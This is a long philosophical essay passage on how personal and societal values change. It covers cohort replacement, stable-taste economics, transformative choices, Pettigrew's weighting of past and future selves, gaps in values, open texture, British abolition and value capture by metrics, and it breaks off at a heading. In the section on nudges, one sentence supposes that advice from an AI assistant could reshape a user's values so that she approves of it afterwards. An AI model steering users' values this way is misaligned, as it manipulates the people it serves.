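Part of the explanation is cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Suppose the oldest fifth of a population dies and a new fifth grows up. If 20% of the old group supported a reform and 70% of the new group do, support in the whole population rises by 10 points (a fifth of the 50-point difference) without anyone changing their mind.

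Researchers can distinguish people changing their minds from younger generations replacing older ones by comparing people born in the same years across successive surveys. If support rises in the population but stays level within each birth cohort, replacement explains the rise. If it rises within every cohort, people are changing their minds. Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, are still needed because a cohort's average can stay level while its members move in opposite directions.

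Recent changes in American opinion seem to have come both from people changing their minds and from generational replacement. Support for gay marriage and for legal marijuana rose quickly in the years Kiley and Vaisey studied. They found lasting changes of mind on gay marriage and on all five other questions about gay rights. On marijuana, they found consistent answers but little lasting change, and concluded that replacement was the main cause. The contrast may be less sharp than this, since their later method detected some updating on marijuana in at least one of the three panels.

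Kiley and Vaisey suggest that the difference comes from how much public attention the two issues received. Between 2006 and 2014, leading Democrats, including Obama, endorsed gay marriage, as did some prominent Republicans. People also made more lasting changes in things that other people help sustain, such as churchgoing and party membership, than in private attitudes.

The balance between the two processes therefore varies from issue to issue. According to Edelmann and colleagues, Stephen Vaisey and Omar Lizardo earlier found that, across many questions, replacement matters somewhat more than changes that affect all ages at once. Views on gender, race and civil liberties mostly fit this pattern. Kiley and Vaisey found no lasting change among adults on more than half of the questions they tested on those subjects.

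For replacement to change a society's views, young people must form different views from their elders. Kiley and Vaisey found some signs that people are still forming their views in early adulthood. People aged 30 or younger showed lasting change, and older people showed none, in whether they thought most people can be trusted and whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. Most questions showed no such difference, though, and on eight of them older people changed more. The survey includes nobody under 18, so if people form many of their moral views in childhood and adolescence, it misses the years when those views change most.

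## Deciding when one's own values will change

A person who expects her values to change has to decide whether to act on her current values or her future ones. She wouldn't face this choice if her values only seemed to change. Surveys can't rule that out, because a person's answers may change permanently while what she ultimately wants stays the same.

### A constant function over deeper goods

The economists Stigler and Becker trace apparent changes of taste to changes in circumstances, and they work out in detail how this could happen. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

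On this account, people want concert tickets or heroin only as a means to deeper goods, such as the enjoyment of music, euphoria or social distinction. They produce these goods by combining their purchases with time and skill. The utility function covers only the deeper goods and stays the same for life. Only the cost of producing each one, which Stigler and Becker call its shadow price, changes.

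Their main example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who noticed that the more good music a man hears, the more he is likely to want. Marshall took this for a change of taste. Stigler and Becker reply that the man has become a better listener, so he gets more out of each hour. The shadow price of a unit of music appreciation is

w / MP − A,

where w is the value of an hour of his time, MP is the appreciation that an extra hour produces, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save him later by making him more skilled.

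Suppose Omar's time is worth $20 an hour, and an hour of Mozart gives him one unit of appreciation at age twenty and two units at forty. If A is $4 at twenty and $2 at forty, the price of a unit falls from $16 ($20 − $4) to $8 ($10 − $2). Omar therefore consumes more appreciation, just as he might buy more apples at half the price, but his utility function does not change. His listening time may rise or fall. If he wants 5 units a week at twenty and 15 at forty, it rises from 5 hours to 7.5, but if he wants only 8 units at forty, it falls to 4 hours.

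Heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose makes later ones less effective. Suppose a user at first needs one dose for each unit of euphoria and later needs two. He may cut back from 10 units a week to 8 and still increase his doses from 10 to 16. On this account, heroin use grows only among people who are reluctant to give up euphoria as its price rises. Stigler and Becker therefore predict that a tax on heroin would reduce addicts' use only a little, whereas a tax on a beneficial habit would reduce that habit a lot.

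Predictions like these could be false. But if heroin users did respond sharply to a tax, Stigler and Becker could keep the assumption of stable tastes and revise only their account of heroin, by suggesting a different skill or deeper good. They admit that the general thesis "does not permit of direct proof", and they defend it as a policy for research. Economists who refuse to explain anything by a change of taste have to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, and they may find one.

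That is a good reason for economists to adopt the policy, but it isn't evidence that Ruth's values stayed the same when she stopped eating beef. To show that, we would need to measure a change in her skills or costs separately from what she ate. The policy doesn't do away with tastes either. Rosenberg (2009) points out in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* that economic theory needs preferences as well as expectations to explain choice, so someone still has to specify what the fixed function contains.

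Some choices are easy even when one's preferences will change. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines ordering an ice cream on Monday for delivery on Friday. He likes lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate at the end. He should order the chocolate, because his aim of enjoying the taste doesn't change.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, contrasts this with the case of Aneri, who can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so she would find police work frustrating. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity much more and be content. It is hard to name a deeper good that she wants throughout, apart from getting whatever she approves of at the time. If only that counted, she should take whichever job she would like more once it had changed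 her, even if the difference were slight. Pettigrew objects that this ignores what she values now.

### When different features of an option matter

A person's preferences may also change because different features of the options start to matter to her. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, call the features that matter to someone at a given time "motivationally salient". In their model, a person has a fixed ranking of combinations of features, which they call her weighing relation. She compares two options by applying that ranking to only the salient features of each.

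Their example involves cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither, and Ruth's three dinners work the same way. A dinner can be tasty, and it can be kind, meaning that no animal suffered for it. Beef from an animal that lived well is both, bean stew is only kind, and beef from an animal that suffered is only tasty. Ruth ranks the combinations in this order: tasty and kind, kind, tasty, neither. Her preferences among the dinners depend on which of these properties are salient.

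| Salient features | Ruth's ranking of the dinners |
|---|---|
| Taste only | Both beef dinners equal, then stew |
| Kindness only | Stew and beef from an animal that lived well equal, then beef from an animal that suffered |
| Both | Beef from an animal that lived well, then stew, then beef from an animal that suffered |
| Neither | All three equal |

Between forty and fifty, Ruth went from preferring beef from an animal that suffered to preferring stew. If only taste was salient to her at forty, and both taste and kindness were at fifty, then her preference changed while her weighing relation stayed fixed. She may have known all along how cattle live, but she would have preferred the stew even at forty if kindness had been salient to her.

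She may instead have often thought about the animals at forty but given their suffering little weight. In that case, the weighing relation itself changed, and the model doesn't explain why. A vivid film about a slaughterhouse might have shown which account is right. If only salience changed, the film could have put her off beef at forty, at least until she stopped thinking about it, but it would have made no difference if she gave suffering little weight.

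Dietrich and List address the worry that a model this flexible could explain anything. They reply that it makes predictions once we add an assumption about which features can be salient, when they are salient, or how the person ranks them. For example, if at most three features can be salient at once, a person can sort options into at most eight levels, because there are only 2 × 2 × 2 combinations, so someone who ranked nine dinners without a tie would refute that version of the model.

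Learning cannot account for all changes in a person's values. A recovering alcoholic may stay out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside, even though he does not expect to learn anything about wine there. People's values also switch back and forth as their surroundings change, whereas someone who has learned a fact does not normally unlearn it when she leaves the room.

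Even so, an economist could still describe preferences as stable by treating the weighing relation as a preference between options as the person perceives them. Dietrich and List allow this, and think psychologists may have to decide which description is better. They therefore disagree with Stigler and Becker less than it seems, since something in the person stays the same in both accounts.

### Choices that change the chooser

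Some decisions seem to change even what these accounts hold fixed. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In an example of a small decision from Oxford University Press (2021), a shopper who needs one of many identical boxes of corn flakes just takes one, since deliberating would be silly. In a big decision, which Ullmann-Margalit calls "opting", the person knows that her choice will transform her and that she cannot undo it, and the option she rejects stays on her mind.

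One of Ullmann-Margalit's cases is a man who puts off having children because his friends became boring when they had them. He eventually has a child, becomes boring in the same way and is happy, though his old self would have been dismayed. Each self may be perfectly consistent, so Ullmann-Margalit doubts that we can call the decision rational or irrational by the usual standard. Her earlier essay *Opting* describes the person who comes out of such a choice as a different person, and contrasts this sharp break with gradual change.

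People probably keep some of their values when they make a life-changing choice. A new father may still care about honesty, his work and his old friends, and he can judge the decision to have a child by the values he held both before and after it. People also seem able to reason well about some choices that would change their values. A man has a good reason not to join a violent gang even if he knows he would come to enjoy it.

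He might instead ask which values he would like to have. Pettigrew thinks that Ullmann-Margalit's view is close to this, and finds two problems with the approach. A person's preferences about her values may change along with those values, so they need not settle the decision. They also have no special authority. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes he preferred Handel could learn to like Handel, or he could give up the wish.

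In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned any other way, such as what it is like to be a parent, and also changes what they care about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example. Paul argues that a woman deciding whether to have a child cannot give parenthood a utility based on what it would be like for her, because she has no way to know. She may also not know which preferences she would have afterwards.

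One reply is that she can treat her future utility like any other unknown. Suppose 70% of parents who were once like her value parenthood at 9 and the other 30% value it at 2. Its expected utility for her is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, which she can compare with her utility for staying childless. Paul objects that someone who decides this way relies on what other people are like instead of her own view of her life. That seems a fair description, but people rely on the same kind of evidence when they choose a medical treatment, and few would call them inauthentic. The reply still leaves open how much her future self should count, even if she can predict what that self will probably think of parenthood.

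The woman may not have a definite preference now either. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing such decisions have any preferences to decide by. If she is constructing her preferences as she deliberates, she has no complete ranking that parenthood could overturn. Becoming a parent may then fill gaps in her preferences as well as reverse some of them.

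Parenthood can transform people who never planned to change, but Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who change on purpose. A student might take a course on classical music because she wants to love it, although it mostly bores her now. Callard thinks the student has a "proleptic" reason, based on a partial grasp of a value she hopes to understand better later. Omar, in Stigler and Becker's account, already wants musical appreciation and becomes more efficient at producing it, whereas the student does not yet know what she would be getting. If she only wanted pleasure, she could drop the course once she found an easier source of it, but if she aspired to love music, she would feel that she had missed something.

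A sceptic can reply that the student has no reason to enrol unless she already values something, such as being cultured, which her love of music would then serve. Callard answers that a partial grasp of music's value can be reason enough to start. This seems right about how people learn to love things, and few students could name an old value that fully explains the new one. But the student may be wrong that there is something to love, and she can't be sure until she has put in the work.

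People whose values seem to change may be discovering what was valuable all along. New parents, for example, often say that holding their baby taught them how important family is. If values are beliefs about what is really worth wanting, a single correct utility function could stay fixed while people's beliefs about it change.

Pettigrew tests this idea on Effie, a twenty-year-old who is thinking of joining the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be really worth 9 or 1, while civilian life is worth 5 either way. Her expected value for soldiering is also 5, so she is indifferent. She expects that by thirty she will be 90% sure of one of these values, which would put soldiering at 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these two results are equally likely, and they average 5. Her present values and her expected future values therefore agree, and she does not have to choose between them.

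Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he thought his later opinion was better informed, he should already have adopted it. He hasn't, so he still has to choose between the two. Pettigrew also finds it implausible that there is only one correct utility function to discover.

### Weighting past, present and future values

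Pettigrew's interest in the problem came from years of wondering whether to adopt a child. He had seen friends become parents and start to value time with their children above time with their friends, and he thought the same might happen to him. He later said he had come to think of himself as a collective of selves with different values.

His proposal is to make the decision using an average of those selves' utilities. In symbols, the utility of an outcome for the purpose of deciding is

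U = a · u(past) + b · u(present) + c · u(future),

where the weights a, b and c add up to 1. As Pettigrew explains, the person combines this average with her present beliefs only. She doesn't need to average her beliefs over time, because her present ones should already take account of what she has learned and what she expects to learn.

Suppose Fernando gives the charity plan a utility of 10 now and will give it 3 when he retires. For the plan that benefits his children, the utilities are 4 now and 9 then. We ignore his past values to keep the example simple. If his present values have a weight of 0.6 and his later ones 0.4, the charity plan scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 and the other plan scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0, so he should choose charity. With equal weights, both plans score 6.5 and he may choose either.

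Pettigrew thinks a utility function measures something real about what a person values at a given time. She then needs a further set of utilities for making decisions, and the question is how to derive them from the utilities that measure her values. He grants that if a utility function were only a summary of a person's preferences, Fernando's present utilities would already include however much he cares about his later ones, and there would be nothing to average.

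The weights also affect how stable Fernando's decisions are. Suppose he always gives 0.6 to whatever he values at the time. When he retires, his new values get 0.6 and his old ones 0.4, so the charity plan scores 5.8 and the other plan 7.0. He would choose charity today and regret it at retirement, even though he followed the same rule both times. He might therefore want to bind his later self, for example with a promise. Giving every self equal weight would keep his decision utilities the same throughout his life, but his present values would have no priority over values he gave up long ago.

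It is also hard to say how much weight people should give to values they have abandoned. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost interest and decided to study physics. If friends now invite her to join a band, it would seem odd for her to accept on the grounds that her younger self would have been thrilled. But if past values count for nothing, she may drop a project for which she made sacrifices over many years.

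The result can also depend on how much detail Ruth uses to describe the outcomes. At forty, she might list "beef" as a single outcome, though her older self would want to know how the animal lived. Pettigrew proposes describing each outcome in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves cares about. This works in principle, but a person about to be transformed may not know what to include.

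Comparing the selves' scales is harder. As with Ruth's dinners, we can double all of a person's utilities without changing the preferences they represent. Doubling Fernando's later utilities makes them 6 and 18. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, charity now scores 8.4 and his children 9.6, so the recommendation reverses although neither self's preferences have changed. The average is therefore meaningless until we know how a unit of utility at forty compares with a unit at seventy.

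Setting each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 would treat a self with strong feelings about its options and a self with mild ones as if they cared equally. Another approach, of a kind Pettigrew considers, is to find something that matters equally to both selves. Suppose Fernando would care as much about avoiding a week of toothache at seventy as at forty. If the toothache makes a difference of 2 on his present scale and 4 on his later scale, we should halve the later numbers. This method is sensible, but it depends on a judgement that the toothache matters equally at both ages, which his preferences at either age cannot confirm.

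The proposal also has to deal with later values that depend on the choice. Suppose Aneri now values conservation work at 6 and police work at 3. Her values will stay the same if she chooses conservation, but if she joins the police, she will come to value police work at 7. If her current values have a weight of 0.6 and her later values 0.4, police work scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.6, so she should choose conservation, which scores 6. If her later values had a weight of 0.8 instead, police work would score 6.2, and she should join the police. Giving more weight to later values therefore gives her more reason to choose whatever would make her easy to satisfy.

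When a choice will change someone's values, it matters which later self judges each option. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives a child now rather than in three months, the child will probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait. This seems a terrible reason not to wait. If she waits, though, she will love the other child just as much. If we judge each option by the values she would have after choosing it, her later love gives her no reason to prefer either, so the choice rests on her present preference for waiting.

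That does not help Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the novel poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it. An average can still favor one option, but she will disagree with that choice once she has made it.

Other people can also exploit the way choices change values. Pettigrew discusses a concern raised by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about nudges, which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others. Someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values, and the same could be true of advice from an AI assistant. Giving less weight to selves whose values are far from her present ones would limit this effect. But it would also count against changes she might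 be right to welcome, such as the music student's, unless the weights also depended on how the change came about.

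## How unsettled values contribute to moral change

In taking his averages, Pettigrew assumes that Fernando has one definite set of values now and will have another at retirement. Many people have no definite set. They have never decided how much animals matter compared with their family's customs, or whether it is dishonest to mislead someone with a remark that is literally true. Some philosophers think that moral change depends on such open questions, because someone whose values already settled every such question would have nothing left to work out.

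### What the thesis claims

The interesting claim about loose values is that moral change needs, or at least comes more easily with, comparisons that a person has not decided and moral concepts that she has not decided how to apply. It would be trivial to claim that only people with loose values revise them, because openness to revision is one kind of value looseness.

Values can change without first being unsettled. A man could rank every pair of options on Monday, have a stroke, and rank them all differently on Tuesday. In one version of Ruth's story, she had a complete ranking of three dinners at forty and a different one at fifty.

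A narrower claim is easier to defend, that a person can justify a moral change by her existing values only if they leave something undecided, provided the change is more than a new belief about the facts. Suppose Ruth's values at forty form a complete utility function u, and she wonders whether to adopt another function, v. Whatever options she faces later, if she chose by u she would pick the one that scores highest on u, so choosing by v could not get her a higher score on u. She may still switch, but her present values give her no reason to unless the switch itself brings her something she wants. If her values leave a question open, however, she can answer it without going against anything she already thinks.

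Ammann, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes three kinds of value change. In replacement, a person gives up one value for another on the same subject, as when someone who saw nothing wrong with eating meat comes to think that animals count. In development, a person adds a value and keeps the old ones, as when someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion too. In refinement, a person works out a value in more detail, as when someone who took honesty to mean never knowingly saying anything false comes to think that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

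Refinement requires some looseness in a person's values, but replacement does not. If the woman had firmly believed that misleading true statements were fine, she would have replaced part of her value instead of refining it. It is less clear whether development requires looseness. If a man's other values already ranked every option without ties, his new compassion would either reverse some of those rankings or make no difference to what he does. It could add rankings without reversing any only if his other values had left some options unranked or tied.

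Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it affects how the person reasons and acts and could have gone another way. If a child were bound to end up with a certain value, we might say she had held it all along in a latent form. But a child's hatred of violence does not seem to determine which view she will hold as an adult. She may become a pacifist, or she may come to support a strong police force because it keeps the peace.

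### Closing a gap

In a third version of Ruth's story, she has no settled view at forty. Suppose her family has roast beef every Sunday, and she wonders whether to serve bean stew instead. The stew scores 8 for animal welfare and 2 for tradition, while the roast scores 4 and 6. Ruth thinks animal welfare deserves a weight somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest going to tradition. Like Nora, she therefore has a set of utility functions, one for each weight in that range.

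If w is the weight on animal welfare, the stew scores 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w, and the roast scores 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w. At a weight of 0.3 the roast leads 5.4 to 3.8, and at 0.7 the stew leads 6.2 to 4.6. Ruth can't rank the two, so she keeps cooking the roast out of habit.

Over the next ten years she learns nothing new about how cattle live, but she thinks about them often and argues about them with her sister. By fifty she believes that any weight below 0.55 is too low for animals. At 0.55 the stew scores 5.3 and the roast 4.9, and the stew's lead grows as the weight rises, so she now prefers the stew. This is a moral change, since she has a lasting judgement that she lacked before, but she hasn't reversed any ranking. Narrowing the range can never reverse one, because an option that scores higher than another at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 also does so at every weight from 0.55 to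 0.7.

If her range at forty had been 0.3 to 0.45, the roast would have scored higher at every weight in that range, and the view she held at fifty would have been a reversal. Only a question that allowed the answer "don't know", like those of Nielsen and Rigotti, could have distinguished the two cases.

The gap explains how Ruth could change without contradicting herself, but not why she sided with the animals. If she had spent those ten years listening to her grandmother's stories about Sunday lunch, she might have narrowed her range to between 0.3 and 0.45 and chosen the roast.

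Nobody seems to have measured how much moral change comes from people filling gaps in their values. Young adults may have more gaps to fill than their elders, and Kiley and Vaisey's survey results weakly support this. If gap-filling is common among the young, cohort replacement could transform a society's morals without anyone reversing a ranking, because each generation would settle some questions differently from its parents when it first formed a view on them.

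### Extending a concept to new cases

Ruth knew what her two values were but not how to weigh them against each other. People can also be unsure what a single value covers. In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most of the concepts people use to describe the world have an "open texture". However carefully we define one, we may meet a case that the definition does not settle. He imagined a creature that looked and purred like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size. We could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, and our past use of the word "cat" does not determine which is correct.

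Open texture differs from vagueness, as Ogleznev explains in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (2022). A vague word such as "bald" already has borderline cases, and a more precise rule can remove them. Open texture is only the possibility of vagueness, and no rule can remove it, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. Some concepts don't have open texture, such as natural number, whose definition settles every case permanently.

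Waismann was mainly interested in empirical concepts. In 1961, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied Waismann's idea to law, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but its writers may never have thought about electric wheelchairs. Brennan's *Open-texture of Moral Concepts* (1977) applied the idea to ethics.

The concept of death illustrates how an unforeseen case can change what people think is right. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped too. Ventilators could keep the heart beating. Surgeons who believed that they must never take vital organs from a living person now had to decide whether such a patient was alive. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting the permanent loss of brain function as death, and many countries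 adopted some version of this. Japan did so only in 1997, and at first only for patients who had agreed to donate their organs. Surgeons in much of the world came to regard taking a beating heart from such a patient as acceptable, without having to give up the rule against killing patients for their organs.

Such decisions need not be arbitrary. AAPAE's *Julius Kovesi on concepts and moral philosophy* explains the philosopher's view that people form concepts because they need to make distinctions. They have a concept of manslaughter, for example, because they need to separate some wrongful killings from others. A concept can always apply to new things, but someone who meets a new case can ask why people needed the distinction.

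Sometimes that question has no single answer either. People use the concept of death to decide when to stop treatment, when to mourn and when to hold a funeral. For most of history, they could use the same event to decide all three. When a patient is on a ventilator, it might make sense to stop treatment but not yet to hold a funeral.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* contains the criticism that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Perhaps "dead" always either applied or did not apply to patients on ventilators, and doctors merely did not know which. The criticism is reasonable for Waismann's example of a cat that grows to a giant size, since biologists might discover what the creature really is. It is less convincing for death, because two doctors could agree on every fact about a patient's body and still disagree about whether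 she had died.

Ammann argues that people are bound to meet such cases, because nobody grows up with a view about everything that might happen. New technology produces many of these cases. Reliable contraception led people to reconsider sex and marriage, and artificial wombs might lead them to reconsider parenthood. A critic who says that people have latent views on all these things would have to accept that people had views on artificial wombs before anyone had thought of one.

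### Revising aims while solving a problem

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people also revise their aims when they find out what pursuing them involves. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he retells Charles Lamb's comic story about people who first taste roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down more houses for more. Dewey remarks that their behaviour would not be absurd if people could value an end separately from the means of getting it.

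A decision theorist can explain the absurdity with one fixed utility function that covers both pork and houses. Dewey's more distinctive claim is that an aim is like a hypothesis. People adopt an aim to deal with a problem, act on it, and see whether they can accept the results. If they can't, they may change the aim as well as the method.

Philip Kitcher applies this view to whole societies in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He thinks early humans invented ethics because they lived closely together but had only limited concern for one another, which led to constant conflict. They agreed on rules that reduced the conflict, the rules caused new problems, and people have been adjusting them ever since. For Kitcher, moral progress means solving such problems better. He does not think this brings societies closer to a final, correct morality, just as improving a medicine need not bring anyone closer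 to a perfect one.

Elizabeth Anderson, another pragmatist philosopher, has tested the view against the history of slavery. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she argues that people can improve moral principles by testing them in "experiments in living", and that they are more likely to correct their biases if everyone affected can help design and interpret the experiments. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) compares this to scientific inquiry.

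### The abolition of British slavery

Anderson opens a lecture on abolition with John Newton, who captained slave ships in the 1750s and later became a clergyman. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade at the time. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

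In 1772 an English court ruled that a master could not force James Somerset, an enslaved man he had brought to England, onto a ship to be sold in Jamaica. No lasting national campaign against the slave trade began for another fifteen years. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes this timing to the American Revolution. He thinks the war and its aftermath created the political and moral climate in which a small group could set out to persuade the British authorities to end the trade.

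That group formed a committee in London in 1787. Within a few years, as HistPhil (2023) describes, pamphlets, poems and sermons about the horrors of the slave trade circulated all over Britain. Local groups petitioned Parliament, and people of different classes and religions stopped buying sugar that enslaved people had grown. In 1792 nearly 400,000 people signed petitions, and the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stalled the movement, but activists in Britain kept campaigning and enslaved people in the Caribbean kept resisting. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and, after a large revolt in Jamaica, passed a law in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire.

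British abolitionists agreed that slavery must end but not on what should replace it, and the law of 1833 did not settle what freedom would mean. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and required most of the people they had enslaved to go on working for them as "apprentices" until 1838. Planters and many officials expected free labour to mean working on the same plantations for wages, but many freed people in Jamaica wanted their own land and left to farm it. Anderson finds similar experiments with free labour in Haiti and the United States, and argues that freed people's disputes over its terms were critical in shaping how societies understood freedom. In these disputes, people were revising an aim while they pursued it, much as Dewey described.

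Anderson doubts that argument alone could have ended slavery. She points out that white abolitionists in America appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God, but many defenders of slavery accepted both principles and disagreed about what they required. Asking slaveholders to imagine being enslaved also had little effect. Anderson thinks that power had biased slaveholders' judgement, and that it took practical resistance, including by enslaved people, to correct it. One country's history is weak evidence for a general conclusion about moral argument. But Newton's life fits that conclusion, since he had seen the inside of a slave ship and still did not turn against the trade until a movement had formed.

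Loose principles helped both abolitionists and slaveholders. Christians disagreed about whom the Golden Rule covered and what it required, so abolitionists could apply it to enslaved Africans without rejecting their religion. For the same reason, devout people had been able to keep slaves for centuries without thinking they were breaking the rule.

### Whether the abolitionists' values had changed

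A simpler explanation is that abolitionists applied values most people in Britain already had. Their emblem was a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", which appealed to a belief few Christians would have denied. Much of their effort also went into gathering and publicizing facts. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson collected records of some 20,000 sailors to find out how many died on slaving voyages, and a widely printed diagram of the ship *Brookes* showed how tightly captains packed their captives. If people learned these facts and drew the obvious conclusion, they changed their beliefs without changing their values.

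This may well be true of many people who signed the petitions, but it can't be the whole explanation for Newton, who knew the facts at first hand. Perhaps his values had condemned the trade all along, and money and habit kept him from admitting it. Anderson's talk of bias points in this direction, because we usually call a judgement biased when it departs from what a person's principles support. To know whether Newton had a gap or a blind spot, we would need to know what he would have concluded in 1750 if he had thought about the trade calmly and had nothing to lose. Slavery's defenders did argue for it at length from principles that their opponents shared. This counts in favour of looseness, because it shows that those principles, at least, did not settle the matter for everyone who held them.

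Brown's work creates a difficulty for both explanations. According to a summary of his view by 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, people in many slave-owning civilisations questioned slavery, and enslaved people sometimes revolted, but no enduring moral campaign against it succeeded before the British one. If ordinary moral values already condemned slavery, we would expect such campaigns to have arisen more often. Imprecise values may have made the change possible, but they cannot explain why it happened in Britain in the 1780s, since Roman values were presumably no more precise and Rome had no abolition movement. To explain the time and place, we need other causes, such as the American War of Independence and perhaps the growth of industry, which gave influence to people who had little money invested in slavery.

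Moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, describe abolition as people coming to see that slavery had always been wrong. This is compatible with the looseness thesis, which is about what people valued. A realist can agree that many Britons had no settled view about enslaved Africans before the campaign and then settled on the correct one.

The realist disagrees with Kitcher about why the new view was better. Kitcher says it solved a problem, but slavery had also solved a problem for planters who wanted cheap labour. Kitcher replies in *Moral Progress* (2021) that a good solution must be one that everyone affected could accept in a well-informed discussion in which they try to understand one another. The realist can then ask why everyone's complaints should count. The threat of revolt doesn't answer this, because a ruthless enough society might prevent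 revolts forever, and slavery there would still be wrong. The realist's position seems stronger to me, but only on the standard for judging moral change, since neither view explains how unsettled people's values were.

### Moral change and moral progress

Ruth could have narrowed her range in either direction, so closing a gap is not in itself an improvement. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell distinguish moral change from moral progress. They argue that people tend to extend moral concern to outsiders when they feel safe, and to withdraw it when disease, scarcity or hostile groups seem to threaten them. A politician who convinces people that a minority is dangerous can therefore reverse earlier progress. Buchanan and Powell also count it as progress when people stop condemning harmless behaviour, such as sex before marriage, so progress does not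 always mean caring about more things.

Hanno Sauer is more optimistic about the direction of change. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he argues that some social mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement. If he is right, unsettled values will tend to change for the better in the long run. But if Brown is right that abolition was far from inevitable, improvement can take a very long time, and one of the clearest examples of progress might never have happened.

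Settled values would not solve this problem, because a man who ranks cruelty above kindness, with no gaps in his ranking, has no reason by his own standards to change. People with unsettled values are easier to talk out of bad values and also out of good ones, so whether their values improve depends heavily on how they come to fill the gaps.

### When a metric settles the question

People sometimes settle an open value by taking over a ready-made version of it. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who wore step-counting Fitbits on holiday in Europe. They would not go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners with a friend when they had not reached their daily target. The step count was simply clearer than anything else they cared about, and Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

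He defines value capture as a process in which someone with rich, subtle or still developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number. That version then comes to dominate her reasoning without her adapting it. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a more recent interview in which he applies the idea to technologies as well as institutions.

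Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how a magazine's rankings affected American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because some schools specialised in research, others in corporate law or in serving poor communities. Afterwards, most applicants simply wanted to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Nguyen thinks their values had changed. Many schools also gave up their distinctive missions, but they may only have been responding to incentives, since a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants.

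A person can be captured without noticing any change in her values. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her papers by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture. It resembles refinement, because she has kept her value and made it more precise, but she did not work out the precise version herself and can't easily adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance on the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then looked for climbs he could do gracefully and began to enjoy himself, whereas someone captured by the scale would have kept trying to advance.

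Institutions have good reasons to use measures that nobody can adjust. In an example Nguyen takes from the historian Theodore Porter, the English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, and only people who knew the area could say how large it was. A distant official can't add up hides reliably, but he can add up acres, because they are the same size everywhere. Acres reveal less, though, about what the land is worth to the people on it.

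Suppose that at forty Ruth had planned her Sunday meals with an app that gave animal welfare a fixed weight of 0.4. The roast would have scored 5.2 and the stew 4.4, so the app would have recommended the roast every week. If she had adopted its scores as her own values, her gap would have closed at once, and she might never have had the ten years of doubt that led her to the stew.

Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always bad. People often buy a Fitbit because they want the numbers to motivate them. He also does not count it as capture if someone uses her step count as a rough guide to her health and stops when her knees hurt. Clarkson's figures on dead sailors were useful in the same way, as evidence for people who already cared about more than the figures.

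His main argument is that people live better when they can tailor their values to their personality and circumstances. This is persuasive about exercise and careers, but less so about what people owe to one another. A planter who tailored his idea of fairness to his circumstances would probably have found a way to keep his slaves. The ban on owning people helped those it protected partly because he could not adapt it to suit himself.

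## Why accountability may need stable values

A planter who could revise his idea of fairness whenever he liked would have been hard to hold to account. Accountability means asking people to answer for what they did, and praising, blaming or sanctioning them for it. This often happens years after the act, and some philosophers think it makes sense only if people's values last. Their arguments start from blame, trust, integrity or the excuses people make, and differ in what they require to stay the same.

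### Parfit's Russian nobleman

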